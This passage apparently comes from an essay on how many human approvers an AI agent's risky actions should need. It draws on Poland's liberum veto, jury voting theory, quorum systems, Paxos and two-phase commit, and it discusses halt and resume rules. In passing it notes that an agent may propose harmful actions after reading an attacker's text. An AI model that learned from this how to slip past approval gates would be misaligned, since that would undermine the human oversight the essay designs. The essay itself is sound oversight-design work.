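Size alone made this likely. The 18th-century Sejm had about 200 deputies. If each of them independently accepted a session's work with a probability of 99%, all 200 would accept it only 13% of the time. And the deputies were not left to chance. Russia and Prussia bribed some of them to use their vetoes against reforms that would have strengthened the Commonwealth. *The Liberum Veto*, a history written as a warning to the European Union and NATO, describes how Moscow exploited the rule. A foreign power that wanted to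 stop a law needed to buy one deputy, and it could choose the cheapest. (Any treaty that gave every state a veto over AI would have the same weak point.)

Polish deputies could get round the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn league with its own rules. A Sejm that met as a confederation decided by majority. The Sejm of 1788–92 became a confederation on its second day. That Sejm held 565 sittings and passed around 500 laws, according to the Polish state archive (AGAD, 2022). An ordinary Sejm lasted about six weeks, so the totals are not directly comparable, but under Augustus III most Sejms had passed nothing. In 1791 the confederated Sejm adopted a constitution that replaced the veto with majority voting, through a procedure that Polish History likens to a coup d'état. Some such manoeuvre was probably unavoidable, because under the normal rules anyone who profited from the veto could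 have vetoed its abolition.

Many historians count the veto among the main causes of the Commonwealth's destruction by its neighbours, which was complete by 1795, but there are two reasons to be careful with that verdict. The veto's worst feature was that one objection cancelled a whole session's work, which a unanimity rule doesn't have to allow. Majority voting also didn't save the country, since it makes bribery harder but doesn't prevent coercion by an army. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, free of the veto but under Russian and Prussian threats, approved the loss of a large part of the country's territory.

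In the University of Oxford's *When is a Parliament not a Parliament?*, the historian Robert Frost defends the institution more directly. He argues that the Sejm did not try to govern, since that was the king's job. Its deputies were delegates of local assemblies, which instructed them and later held them to account, and unanimity grew out of that tie to local consent. He finds the veto no more absurd than the filibuster in the US Congress, and credits the Sejm with eventually reforming itself. The reform supports his defense less than it seems to, because the Sejm managed it only after suspending the veto.

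### The case for unanimity

The oldest argument for unanimity is consent. Frost quotes a principle of Roman law that what touches all should be discussed and approved by all. If everyone who might suffer from an action has freely agreed to it, nobody is being sacrificed for the benefit of the others. Majority approval doesn't guarantee this. In the running example, three approvers could decide to cancel the old credentials on the busiest shopping day of the year, knowing that the payments service will go down and its owner will be blamed.

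The argument is strong when the people with vetoes are the people who bear the harm, but often they are not. In Poland "all" meant the nobles, as Frost acknowledges, and the peasants who worked their land had no say. Bet On It's *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* recounts how the American politician John C. Calhoun used Poland as an example when he defended government by "concurrent majority", in which each major interest can block the others. Calhoun wanted that protection for the slaveholding states, and the people they enslaved would have had no veto.

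Among the five approvers, the owner of the payments service has a lot to lose from a botched replacement, the compliance officer has less, and the AI reviewer has no service to lose. The company's customers, who may have the most at stake, are not on the panel. Giving only the payments owner a veto, limited to actions that affect her service, would satisfy the consent argument better than giving all five approvers a veto over everything.

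Blocking an action also affects people. If the credentials stay in place, the thief keeps reading customers' data without their consent. Unanimity protects people from changes they haven't agreed to, but not from harm that is already happening, so it works as a rule of consent only when everyone can tolerate the existing situation.

A veto can also protect a minority from a hostile majority. Roháč (2008), in *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic*, argues that this was the liberum veto's main achievement. He credits the veto with securing religious freedom and peace within the deeply divided Commonwealth while much of Europe fought over faith. He doubts that the veto alone destroyed the state, but he thinks unanimity was unwarranted in defence matters, especially in an emergency. It's hard to know how much of the peace to credit to the rule,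 because religious tolerance had other support. Roháč notes that the whole Sejm had joined a confederation for religious tolerance in 1573, long before the veto's most active period.

His distinction between religion and defence is still useful. Blocking a law on religion leaves people free to worship as before, while blocking one on defence leaves the border open. The same test works for AI agents. A veto does little harm when it stops an agent from publishing customers' records, but much more when it stops the agent from shutting out an intruder.

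Under unanimity, one honest and careful approver is enough to prevent a wrongful approval, a guarantee that no lower threshold offers. But a single compromised approver can also block a useful action. Which rule is safer therefore depends on whether the attacker wants an action approved, as someone trying to get into the system would, or blocked, as someone already inside might.

The argument from caution is about actions that nobody can undo. If the company wrongly blocks the deletion of an old database, it can still delete it next week, but it can't recover the data after wrongly approving the deletion. The arithmetic favours unanimity here as heavily as it favoured the majority rule before. If each of five approvers independently has a 10% chance of approving a harmful action, at least three will approve it about once in 117 such proposals, and all five will approve it once in 100,000.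 Whether that reduction justifies the extra blocks depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

This argument is weaker than it looks because blocking can be irreversible too. The association's 2025 ballots are permanently unreadable, and if a thief copies data during a three-day wait, the copying can't be undone. A rule requiring caution should therefore allow a veto only where the worst result of acting is clearly worse than the worst result of waiting.

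The other weakness is that the figure of 0.1 may be too low, since shared responsibility can make each approver less careful, as Schrock warned. The Stanford Law School essay makes the same criticism of committees, based on experience rather than measurement. If each approver's chance of passing a harmful action rises from 0.1 to 0.3, unanimity lets through about one harmful action in 400 instead of one in 100,000. Unanimity can also put pressure on a lone doubter. An approver who knows that the other four have already said yes may reasonably wonder whether they saw something she missed, and she knows that her no will block the action. Collecting the verdicts separately, before anyone sees the others', removes some of that pressure.

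### Stopping a system and starting it again

Besides a rule for starting an agent, the company needs a rule for stopping it. The fewer people it takes to stop the agent, the more people must agree to let it continue. If any one of five people can press stop, the agent keeps running only while all five let it. In general, if any h of N people can halt a system, it continues only while at least N − h + 1 of them refrain.

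This form of unanimity is milder than the one at the approval gate, because the agent keeps running if an approver doesn't respond. An approver who is asleep blocks a proposal that needs all five approvals, but doesn't halt a running agent. Absence, perhaps the most common of the four causes, is therefore no longer a problem, but honest mistakes, hold-outs and compromised accounts still are.

Suppose the agent is part of the way through replacing the credentials. If the run is going wrong, each of the five has a 50% chance of noticing in time. If it is going well, each has a 2% chance of pressing stop by mistake. Assuming that they act independently:

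| Who can halt the agent | Bad run halted | Good run halted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 96.9% | 9.6% |
| Any three of five | 50.0% | Less than 0.01% |

Letting one person halt the agent catches nearly all bad runs but also interrupts almost one good run in ten. The interruptions matter more when a run is harder to resume.

If resuming requires all five approvers, the person who pressed stop has a permanent veto, which brings back the unanimity trap. If it requires a majority, one person can force the group to look again but can't keep the run stopped once three colleagues have reviewed it and are satisfied. If the person who stopped a good run still refuses to resume it, and each of the other four approves with a probability of 0.9, at least three of them approve 94.8% of the time. Well under one percent of good runs then end in a lasting stop, so most of the 9.6% that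 are stopped are only delayed.

The reverse rule, under which a majority must agree to halt and any one person can resume, is much worse for a dangerous system. Three of the five people have to notice the problem and respond while the agent is still working. Once they stop it, one careless colleague or someone using a stolen account can restart it. Keeping the agent stopped would therefore require all five to agree, and this is where a unanimity rule does the most harm.

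If one person can halt a run and a majority can resume it, the temporary veto becomes permanent when the same person can halt the run again as soon as the others resume it. The company can prevent this by requiring new evidence for a second halt of the same run, or by requiring a second person to join in. Repeated halts also expose a compromised account, while a silent refusal to approve the run does not. In the Sejm, one deputy could halt a session, and no majority could resume it unless the members had formed a confederation.

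The rule also assumes that stopping is safe. If the agent has cancelled the old credentials for half of the services but not yet delivered the new ones, stopping it locks those services out. The agent should therefore keep the old credentials valid until every service has confirmed that the new ones work, so that anyone can stop the process at any point without breaking something. If stopping can't be made safe, as with an agent that keeps a hospital's alarm system running, the thresholds should be swapped so that one person can keep the agent running or restart it, but several must agree to switch it off.

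## Choosing a threshold from error rates and costs

To decide whether a higher threshold is worth the extra wrongful blocks, a company needs estimates of how often its approvers err, how often its agent proposes something bad, and how much each kind of mistake costs. It can calculate the best threshold from those estimates.

### The model

Suppose each approver approves a good action (one that should go ahead) with probability a, and a bad action with probability b. A share π of the agent's proposals are good. A wrongful block is a loss of one unit and a wrongful approval is a loss of C units, so C = 100 means letting a bad action through is a hundred times worse than stopping a good one. Approvers decide independently, and a missing response counts as a refusal.

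Before anyone responds, the odds that the proposed action is good are π to 1 − π. Each approval multiplies those odds by a/b, because a good action is a/b times as likely as a bad one to receive an approval. Each missing approval divides them by (1 − b)/(1 − a). The action should go ahead if the final odds are at least C to 1, the odds at which acting and blocking have the same expected cost.

With s approvals out of N, the condition is therefore:

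π/(1 − π) × (a/b)^s ÷ ((1 − b)/(1 − a))^(N − s) ≥ C

Taking natural logarithms and solving for s gives the best threshold:

k = [ln((1 − π)C/π) + N × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))] / [ln(a/b) + ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))], rounded up

The formula works only if a is greater than b, since otherwise an approval is no evidence that the action is good.

The result comes from economists who study how groups should pool their judgments. Nitzan and Paroush (1984) proved it in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision* for experts who are as good at recognising a bad option as a good one, so b = 1 − a. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) generalised the earlier results in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) use separate error rates for good and bad proposals in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*,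 as the formula here does.

When b = 1 − a, the formula simplifies to N/2 plus an adjustment, ln((1 − π)C/π) / (2 × ln(a/b)). If half the proposals are bad and both mistakes cost the same, the adjustment is zero, and the best threshold for an odd number of approvers is a majority. The adjustment measures how far a problem is from this balance of proposals and costs.

### Five approvers and a change of credentials

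Take the five approvers who decide whether the agent can replace the company's credentials. Let a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and π = 0.99, so one proposal in a hundred is bad. The odds start at 99 to 1 that the proposal is good. Each approval multiplies them by nine and each missing approval divides them by nine:

| Approvals out of five | Odds that the action is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 596 |
| 1 | 1 to 7.4 |
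| 2 | 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 891 to 1 |
| 4 | 72,171 to 1 |
| 5 | 5.8 million to 1 |

The best threshold is the number of approvals in the first row where the odds reach C to 1. That is three approvals for C = 100, four for C = 1,000 or C = 10,000, and five for C = 100,000. If C is above 5.8 million, the formula gives six, so no vote by the five-person panel could justify the action, and the company should either forbid it or find more approvers.

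A simple majority is enough even though a mistake is a hundred times worse than a delay, because bad proposals are about a hundred times rarer than good ones and the two ratios nearly cancel. If the agent had just read an attacker's text and half of its proposals were bad, the odds that a proposal with three approvals was good would be only 9 to 1, and C = 100 would call for four approvals. A company could reasonably set a higher threshold for proposals that an agent makes after reading untrusted material.

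The choice of threshold matters more in some places than in others. Out of 100,000 proposals, 99,000 are good and 1,000 are bad, and each threshold leads to these expected mistakes and total costs:

| Threshold | Wrongful blocks | Wrongful approvals | Cost if C = 100 | Cost if C = 1,000 | Cost if C = 10,000 | Cost if C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 847 | 8.56 | 1,703 | 9,407 | 86,447 | 856,847 |
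| 4 | 8,065 | 0.46 | 8,111 | 8,525 | 12,665 | 54,065 |
| 5 | 40,541 | 0.01 | 40,542 | 40,551 | 40,641 | 41,541 |

At C = 1,000, three approvals cost only about 10% more than four, so the choice between them matters little. Unanimity costs nearly five times as much as four approvals at that value, and at C = 100 it costs 24 times as much as a majority. Underestimating C is just as expensive. If C is really 100,000, the majority rule costs about twenty times as much as unanimity.

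Nobody knows C precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough. Any value between 891 and 72,171 leads to the same threshold of four.

### What unanimity buys

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority lowers the share of bad actions that pass from 0.86% to 0.001%. Most of that reduction comes from the fourth approval, which lowers the share to 0.046%. Requiring a fifth prevents one more wrongful approval in about 2,200 bad proposals. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, it prevents one wrongful approval in about 222,000 proposals and blocks about 72,000 good actions that would have passed with four approvals. Requiring the fifth approval makes sense for an action that could destroy the company, but for few others.

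Even when C = 100,000 and unanimity is the best rule for five people, a company can do better by adding people. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the decision depends on how far approvals outnumber missing approvals, and C = 100,000 requires a lead of more than three. A panel of five reaches that lead only if everyone approves, but a panel of seven reaches it with six approvals and a panel of nine with seven.

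| Rule | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59.0% | 0.001% |
| Six of seven | 85.0% | 0.0006% |
| Seven of nine | 94.7% | 0.0003% |

Requiring seven of nine approvals produces fewer errors of both kinds than requiring five of five. It takes four more people's time, and the comparison assumes that the added approvers are as careful as the first five and don't share their mistakes.

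### How approvers behave changes the answer

The best threshold also depends on why approvals go missing. Suppose the five approvers are just as good at judging proposals, but each is unavailable one time in five. Then a falls to 0.72 and b to 0.08. An approval still multiplies the odds by nine, but a missing one now divides them by only 3.3, because the approver may just have been unavailable. The best threshold drops from four to three for C = 1,000 and from five to four for C = 100,000, so absences weaken the case for unanimity even for very dangerous actions.

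Lax approvers strengthen the case for unanimity. Suppose each approves 99% of good actions but also half of the bad ones. An approval then only doubles the odds that an action is good, while a refusal divides them by fifty, so even one refusal deserves attention. Unanimity is best for any C from about 31 to about 3,000, and it still lets 95% of good actions through.

The hard number to estimate is b. A company whose agent makes a thousand proposals a year may get only ten bad ones, and it may not find out about the bad ones it approved until something breaks. It could plant harmless test proposals with known faults and count how many approvers catch each one. Approvers who know about the tests may read more carefully, though, which would make b look better than it normally is.

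If some approvers are better than others, the best rule gives them more weight. Nitzan and Paroush show that an expert who is right with probability p should get a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the head of security is right 90% of the time and the other four approvers are each right 60% of the time. Her weight is 2.20 and theirs is 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. When the two mistakes are balanced, the best rule is therefore to follow her decision, even if the other four all disagree.

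A sensible company would not let one expert's vote control its production credentials, because a thief would then need only one password. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that every expert is trying to help, so it leaves out the risk of a compromised approver. Equal votes give up some accuracy to protect against that risk.

### The cost of reaching agreement

So far, a wrongful approval has cost the company C, no matter who suffers from it. In The Calculus of Consent (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock instead asked which rule an individual would choose before knowing which decisions would come up. That person faces two costs. The first is the harm that other people's decisions may do to her when she dissents. It falls as the threshold rises and disappears under unanimity, because she can veto anything. The second is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement.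 It increases with the threshold and climbs steeply near unanimity, where each remaining hold-out can demand something in return for agreeing. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

A majority has no special status in this theory. The best threshold may be two fifths for routine matters and nine tenths for matters that could ruin someone. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, an experimental study, credits Buchanan and Tullock with arguing early on that institutions should take account of how strongly people care. It also notes that Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority is best when nobody has more at stake on one side than on the other. The credentials panel doesn't meet that condition because the payments owner has the most to lose, and a single value of C for the whole company doesn't reflect that.

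*On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) models a committee that sees one proposal at a time and can't amend it. Members either accept the proposal or wait for another, and waiting lowers their payoff. Each proposal has a common value, the same for everyone, and a personal value, positive for some members and negative for others. In the paper's worked example, the common value is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 3, and the personal value anywhere between −1 and 1.

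In a large committee of patient members, majority rule gives each member an average payoff of 3, the most they could hope for. A two-thirds rule gives 2.67 and unanimity gives 2. Under all three rules, members hold out for a proposal with a common value close to 3. Such a proposal passes readily under majority rule because about half the members also like it for personal reasons. Under unanimity, it must also satisfy the member who dislikes it most, and proposals that good are so rare that waiting for one reduces the average payoff by a third.

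Thresholds below one half do badly for another reason. With a threshold of one quarter, members accept mediocre proposals for fear that another quarter of the committee will soon pass a worse one, so the average payoff is 2.5.

The result depends on members being unable to change what they vote on. Compte and Jehiel also study a version in which members bargain over how to divide a gain of varying size. Unanimity is best in that version, because a majority can settle for a small gain and leave the others with nothing, while a group that must satisfy everyone waits for a larger one. An approver who can only click yes or no on an agent's plan fits the first model. If approvers can send the plan back for changes that meet their objections, unanimity has fewer drawbacks. For instance, the payments owner might accept the replacement if the agent moves the cut-over to a quiet night.

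The model is also about large committees. In a small committee with very patient members, unanimity can be best even when nobody can amend anything. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* reports laboratory experiments in which unanimity always gave the committee the best result. Compte and Jehiel's theorem is therefore a weaker argument against unanimity for five approvers than for an assembly of two hundred.

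Impatience can also distort a decision. In a model by Suen (2012), members choose when to stop deliberating, and those who want to stop early look for allies among colleagues who are impatient or have little at stake. Under majority rule, a single very impatient member can rush the group into a decision. A supermajority rule prevents this and, unlike unanimity, also keeps one endlessly patient member from holding up the group. The error formula doesn't account for this advantage of requiring four of five approvals, which seems relevant when approvers are hurrying to clear a queue.

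### When one approval is enough

The opposite extreme is a threshold of one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of agents who all want the common good and can each take some initiative that affects everyone. If each agent acts on her own judgment, the group takes the initiative more often than it should. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse.

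When one approval is enough to act, the most optimistic approver decides, and a large group is likely to include someone who is too optimistic. The unilateralist's curse can therefore arise even when no one is reckless. If each approver independently has a 10% chance of approving a bad action, the chance that at least one approves it is 41% with five approvers and 88% with twenty.

An approver can correct for this by treating the others' failure to approve as evidence. If four colleagues have reviewed a proposal and refused, the odds that the action is good are only 1 to 7.4 even after counting her own favorable judgment, so it is probably bad. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position defer more to the group.

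Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg admit that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity, and the critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this against them. A group that never lets anyone act alone also loses some good initiatives. In the five-approver example, requiring only one approval (k = 1) is best when a wrongful block does more than about seven times as much harm as a wrongful approval. That ratio could hold for sounding a fire alarm, but it's hard to believe for cancelling a company's passwords.

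### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each approver votes honestly, saying yes if the action looks good to her and no if it looks bad. But an approver who considers when her vote would change the result may vote differently, even if she only wants the right outcome.

Suppose the company requires unanimity and C = 1,000. The operations engineer sees something in the preview that worries her. If any of the other four approvers refuses, the gate will block the action whatever she does, so her vote matters only if all four have approved. Given four favourable judgments and her one doubt, the odds that the action is good are 72,171 to 1, well above the 1,000 to 1 she needs. She should therefore approve, even though the panel will then never learn of her doubt.

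Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out what happens when every juror reasons this way. If all doubters voted yes, a yes would carry no information, so jurors could not sensibly rely on each other's votes. The paper therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which nobody can do better by changing only her own vote. In that equilibrium, a doubter votes yes some of the time, which for the five approvers with C = 1,000 means 22% of the time. At that rate, four approvals and one private doubt leave the odds at exactly 1,000 to 1, so a doubter has no reason to prefer either vote.

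The effect on the panel's mistakes is large:

| Rule and behaviour | Good actions that pass | Bad actions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five, honest | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| Five of five, honest | 59.0% | 0.001% |
| Five of five, strategic | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Nine of nine, strategic | 62.4% | 0.39% |

When approvers vote strategically, unanimity lets through over two hundred times as many bad actions as when they vote honestly. It then approves bad actions and blocks good ones more often than a four-of-five rule does, and enlarging the panel to nine makes both errors more common. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found the same for juries. Unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person can rise with the size of the jury.

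The temptation to vote dishonestly disappears when the threshold is right. Under four of five, the engineer's vote matters only if exactly three of the others approve. If she has doubts too, three approvals and two doubts give odds of 891 to 1, which is below 1,000, so she refuses, as an honest voter would. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich report that David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks had shown that, for equally competent members, the best rule is the one under which honest voting is an equilibrium. They add that the best threshold is the same whether members are strategic, naive or a mixture of the two. According to *Committee decisions*, honest voting remains an equilibrium under the best rule even if members disagree somewhat about the costs.

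The formula therefore still holds when approvers act strategically. If C = 100,000, odds of 72,171 to 1 are too low, so the engineer refuses under unanimity as well. She has a reason to approve despite her doubts only if unanimity is stricter than the costs justify. A company that requires five approvals for everything as a precaution could end up less safe than one that requires four.

### Coughlan's reply

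Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) objects that Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model jury is unlike a real one because it treats every verdict short of unanimous guilt as an acquittal. As Povilonis (2026) explains, 49 American states require a unanimous jury to acquit as well as to convict in serious criminal cases. A split jury is hung, which can lead to a new trial.

When a split jury results in a mistrial, a juror's vote matters if the other eleven agree. She chooses between a conviction and a mistrial if they vote guilty, and between a mistrial and an acquittal if they vote not guilty. Her vote to acquit no longer frees someone the other eleven believe guilty, and her vote to convict can prevent a deserved acquittal. Coughlan shows that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

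An approval gate usually resembles Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury, since one refusal blocks the action permanently. A company can make it more like Coughlan's by sending a refused proposal to a new hearing with more evidence, but this works only if waiting for the hearing does little harm. When the engineer approves at odds of 72,171 to 1 with C = 1,000, the expected harm from her being wrong is about 1/72 of the harm from a wrongful block. If waiting for another hearing does more harm than that, she still does better to approve.

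Coughlan also argues that jurors talk. If they share their evidence before voting, each can vote on everything the group knows instead of guessing what the others saw. The engineer says what worries her, and her colleagues either explain it or change their minds. This is the simplest remedy when approvers want the same thing, and a gate can support it by collecting comments before votes.

It works less well among people with different interests. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013), in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, note that Coughlan himself proved that in the classical model, members who might still disagree after hearing all the evidence won't all report their own part of it truthfully. The payments owner, for example, may overstate a risk to her service because she cares about outages more than the others do. Deimen and colleagues find that truthful reporting is possible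 in more cases when the model allows pieces of evidence to support or contradict one another. Feddersen also told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that he doubted unanimity encourages discussion as much as people suppose.

### Tests in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Each subject received a private clue about which of two states, representing guilt and innocence, was true. The group then voted under either a majority or a unanimity rule.

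Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. It is surprising that so many people without training in game theory voted this way.

Under unanimity, however, the groups' rate of wrongful convictions fell from about 19% to about 3% as group size increased from three to six, whereas the theory predicted a rise of a few percentage points. A likely explanation is that people vote less consistently than the theory requires. One stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction under unanimity, and a group of six is more likely to produce one than a group of three. Stray votes also free the guilty, which is the usual drawback of unanimity.

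The experiment supports the worry about individual approvers more than the claim that larger unanimous panels are more dangerous. Hiding the votes wouldn't remove the incentive, because the engineer can reason about the case in which there are four approvals without seeing them. Voting in turn doesn't help in theory either. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed that the same predictions hold when jurors vote one after another. Asking each approver to record her doubts separately from her vote would at least preserve the information that a strategic yes conceals.

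## How many failures a threshold survives

Choosing a threshold from error rates requires estimates that a company may not have. It also treats errors as random, but a thief who has stolen two approvers' accounts will use both on the same proposal. A company can instead count how many approvers might fail at once in the worst case and choose a threshold that still gives the right result.

Suppose up to x approvers may wrongly say yes to a bad action, and up to y may fail to approve a good one because they are missing or wrongly refuse. A bad action can then collect at most x approvals, so the gate is certain to block it only if k is at least x + 1. A good action can count on N − y approvals, so it is certain to pass only if k is at most N − y. A threshold that is both safe and live must therefore satisfy:

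x + 1 ≤ k ≤ N − y

Such a threshold exists only if x + y is less than N. For five approvers:

| May wrongly say yes (x) | May be missing or wrongly refuse (y) | Thresholds that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

A threshold of k approvals on a panel of N survives k − 1 wrong approvals and N − k missing ones. The two numbers always add up to N − 1. On a panel of five, unanimity survives four wrong approvals but no missing ones, while the majority rule survives two of each.

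A stolen account can do either kind of damage, so if up to f accounts may be compromised, x = y = f and the condition becomes f + 1 ≤ k ≤ N − f. The smallest panel that meets it has N = 2f + 1 members. Both ends of the range then equal f + 1, so only a majority threshold works. If one account is stolen and another approver is on holiday, x = 1 and y = 2, so a panel of five can use a threshold of two or three.

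Some companies keep k fixed as N grows. Shamir describes a company in which any three executives can sign a cheque, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. With ten executives, the company can still pay its bills when seven are away. Three of ten is far from a majority, but that hardly matters here because cheques seldom conflict with each other.

The count x has to include all the accounts a thief still controls, even if he stole them months apart. Shamir recommends changing the pieces of a shared key frequently so that a thief can't combine old pieces with new ones. Resetting approvers' logins regularly has a similar effect.

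### Copies of a database

Computer scientists turned to majority voting in the 1970s to keep several copies of a database consistent. Suppose a database has three entries that all equal 1 and must always add up to 3. One user's update changes the first entry to −1 and the second to 3. Another user, working from the same starting values, changes the second entry to −1 and the third to 3. Each update alone keeps the total at 3, but applying both makes it 1 or 5, depending on the order.

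*A Majority Consensus Approach to Concurrency Control for Multiple Copy Databases* (Thomas, 1979) describes a scheme in which each site that holds a copy votes for an update only if the data behind it are still current and the site has no conflicting update pending. An update needs a majority of the sites. Any two majorities share a site, and that site won't vote for two conflicting updates. Thomas rejected locking every copy during an update because every site would have to be reachable, which made it "even more vulnerable" to outages than letting one central site control all updates.

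Gifford's *Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (1979) set separate thresholds for reading and writing. A write needs w votes and a read needs r, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes, so that every reader reaches at least one up-to-date copy. One of his examples has three copies, each unavailable 1% of the time. If a write must reach all three, any single copy can serve a reader, and reads fail about once in a million. But writes fail 3% of the time, three times as often as they would with only one copy. A majority rule for writes would reduce that to 0.03%.

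Gifford's condition also applies to an auditor looking for someone who signed a past action. Under unanimity the auditor can ask any one of the five approvers, but under the majority rule the auditor may have to ask three. The inequality doesn't account for this advantage of unanimity.

### Paxos and Raft

*The Part-Time Parliament* (Lamport, 1998) describes an imaginary parliament on the Greek island of Paxos. Its members keep leaving the chamber, yet their copies of the record never contradict each other. The members stand for servers, and the parliament's method, also called Paxos, became a standard way for servers to agree on what to record.

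Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, explains the method in two steps. A server that wants to record an entry first gives its proposal a number and asks the others to promise to ignore any proposal with a lower number. Each server's reply also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. If a majority replies, the proposer must then ask them to accept the entry from the highest-numbered proposal reported, or its own entry if none was reported. The choice is final once a majority has accepted it.

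Suppose servers A, B and C out of five accept the entry "cancel tonight", and then A and B crash. Any later proposer needs three replies, which can only come from C, D and E. C reports "cancel tonight", so the proposer has to put forward the same entry, and the decision survives both crashes.

Two proposers can still delay each other indefinitely by issuing ever higher numbers. Paxos therefore uses a leader, but needs one only to make progress. If two servers both act as leader, agreement may take longer, but the servers can't reach two different decisions.

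*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduces Raft, an alternative to Paxos designed to be easier to understand. In Raft, everything goes through an elected leader, and the system works as long as a majority of the servers are running and can communicate.

Both protocols assume that servers may stop but never send false messages, so x = 0. The inequality alone would then allow a threshold of one. The protocols still require a majority because the servers are choosing between rival entries, and two smaller groups could choose different ones. A panel of 2f + 1 can therefore tolerate f dishonest members when voting on a single proposal, or f crashed members when choosing between rival proposals, but not f dishonest members when choosing between rival proposals.

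### Why majorities are the most available

If any two groups that can decide must share a member, no rule survives the loss of an arbitrary half of the members, because each half would have to be able to decide without the other and the two halves have nobody in common. The most failures such a rule can survive is therefore floor((N−1)/2). Vukolić notes in *The Origin of Quorum Systems* that majorities reach this limit.

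Groups can overlap without being majorities. Vukolić describes an arrangement of seven members in seven trios, any two of which share exactly one person. Any of these trios could then approve an action with three approvals instead of the four a majority needs. But if all three members of one trio are away, every other trio is also missing a member, so no trio can approve the action. After any three absences, the four remaining members could still approve it under majority rule.

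The majority rule is also the best of these systems when absences are random, provided each member is equally reliable, fails independently and is available more than half the time. Amir and Wool (1998), in *Optimal availability quorum systems*, credit this result to Daniel Barbara and Hector Garcia-Molina. For example, suppose five approvers are each available 90% of the time, and split them into security, operations and compliance on one side and the payments owner and the AI reviewer on the other. At most one of these groups can have the power to approve by itself, because any two groups with that power must share a member. The probability that only the first three are available is 0.9³ × 0.1², or 0.73%. For only the other two it is 0.9² × 0.1³, or 0.08%, so it is better to give the power to the three. The larger group is the better choice in all 16 ways to split the panel, and the majority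 rule always gives it the power to approve.

If members are available less than half the time, the best overlapping system is a "monarchy", in which one member decides. For example, if each approver is available 40% of the time, at least three of five are available only 32% of the time. Brooker, an engineer, calls this result deeply counter-intuitive in *Quorum Availability* (2021). He adds that failure rates this high usually have a shared cause, such as a power cut, in which case the calculation no longer applies.

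Amir and Wool give one member an extra vote when the total number of votes is even. For four approvers who are each away one day in ten, this cuts the share of days on which they can't approve anything from 5.2% to 2.8%. That is exactly the figure for three approvers with one vote each, so adding the fourth now leaves availability unchanged instead of reducing it.

When members differ in reliability, the best weights follow the logarithmic formula that Nitzan and Paroush derived for experts. A member that has never failed would get infinite weight and decide every vote alone. Amir and Wool calculated weights for 14 machines from six months of records and adjusted the figures so that no machine counted as perfect. A company that bases approvers' votes on their past performance should make the same adjustment.

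### Two-phase commit

Some database transactions also require unanimity. A transfer between two banks must happen at both or at neither, and a majority vote can't help if one of them has closed the account.

The usual method is two-phase commit. In the first phase, a coordinator asks each participant whether it is ready. A participant that can do its part saves the details where a crash won't erase them and replies that it is prepared. After that, it can't back out by itself. In the second phase, the coordinator tells everyone to go ahead if all are prepared, or to abort if any participant has refused or taken too long to answer.

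Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe two ways two-phase commit can fail. If a participant fails before it replies, the coordinator usually aborts and everyone can move on. If the coordinator fails after every participant has prepared to commit, the participants don't know what it decided. They can't safely commit, because it may have aborted, and they can't safely abort, because it may have told one of them to commit. They have to wait until someone repairs the coordinator.

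Earlier attempts to fix this appointed a new coordinator when the old one failed. Gray and Lamport knew of no such protocol with a complete, proven algorithm. One standard textbook, for example, didn't explain what a participant should do if two processes both claim to be the coordinator.

Paxos Commit replaces the single coordinator of two-phase commit with 2F + 1 servers, where F is the number that may fail. Two-phase commit is the special case F = 0. The servers use Paxos to record each participant's answer, so a new leader can recover the answers from any majority. If a participant stays silent, the leader can have the servers record "aborted" for it. The servers therefore reach a decision as long as F + 1 of them are working and can communicate. With five participants and F = 1, Paxos Commit takes 17 messages, compared with 12 for two-phase commit.

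Paxos Commit removes the stall, but one participant's refusal still aborts the transaction, because that participant may be unable or unwilling to do its part. Similarly, a company that requires all five approvers to agree can add backup gates so that a crash doesn't stall a fully approved action, but the payments owner's refusal still blocks the action.

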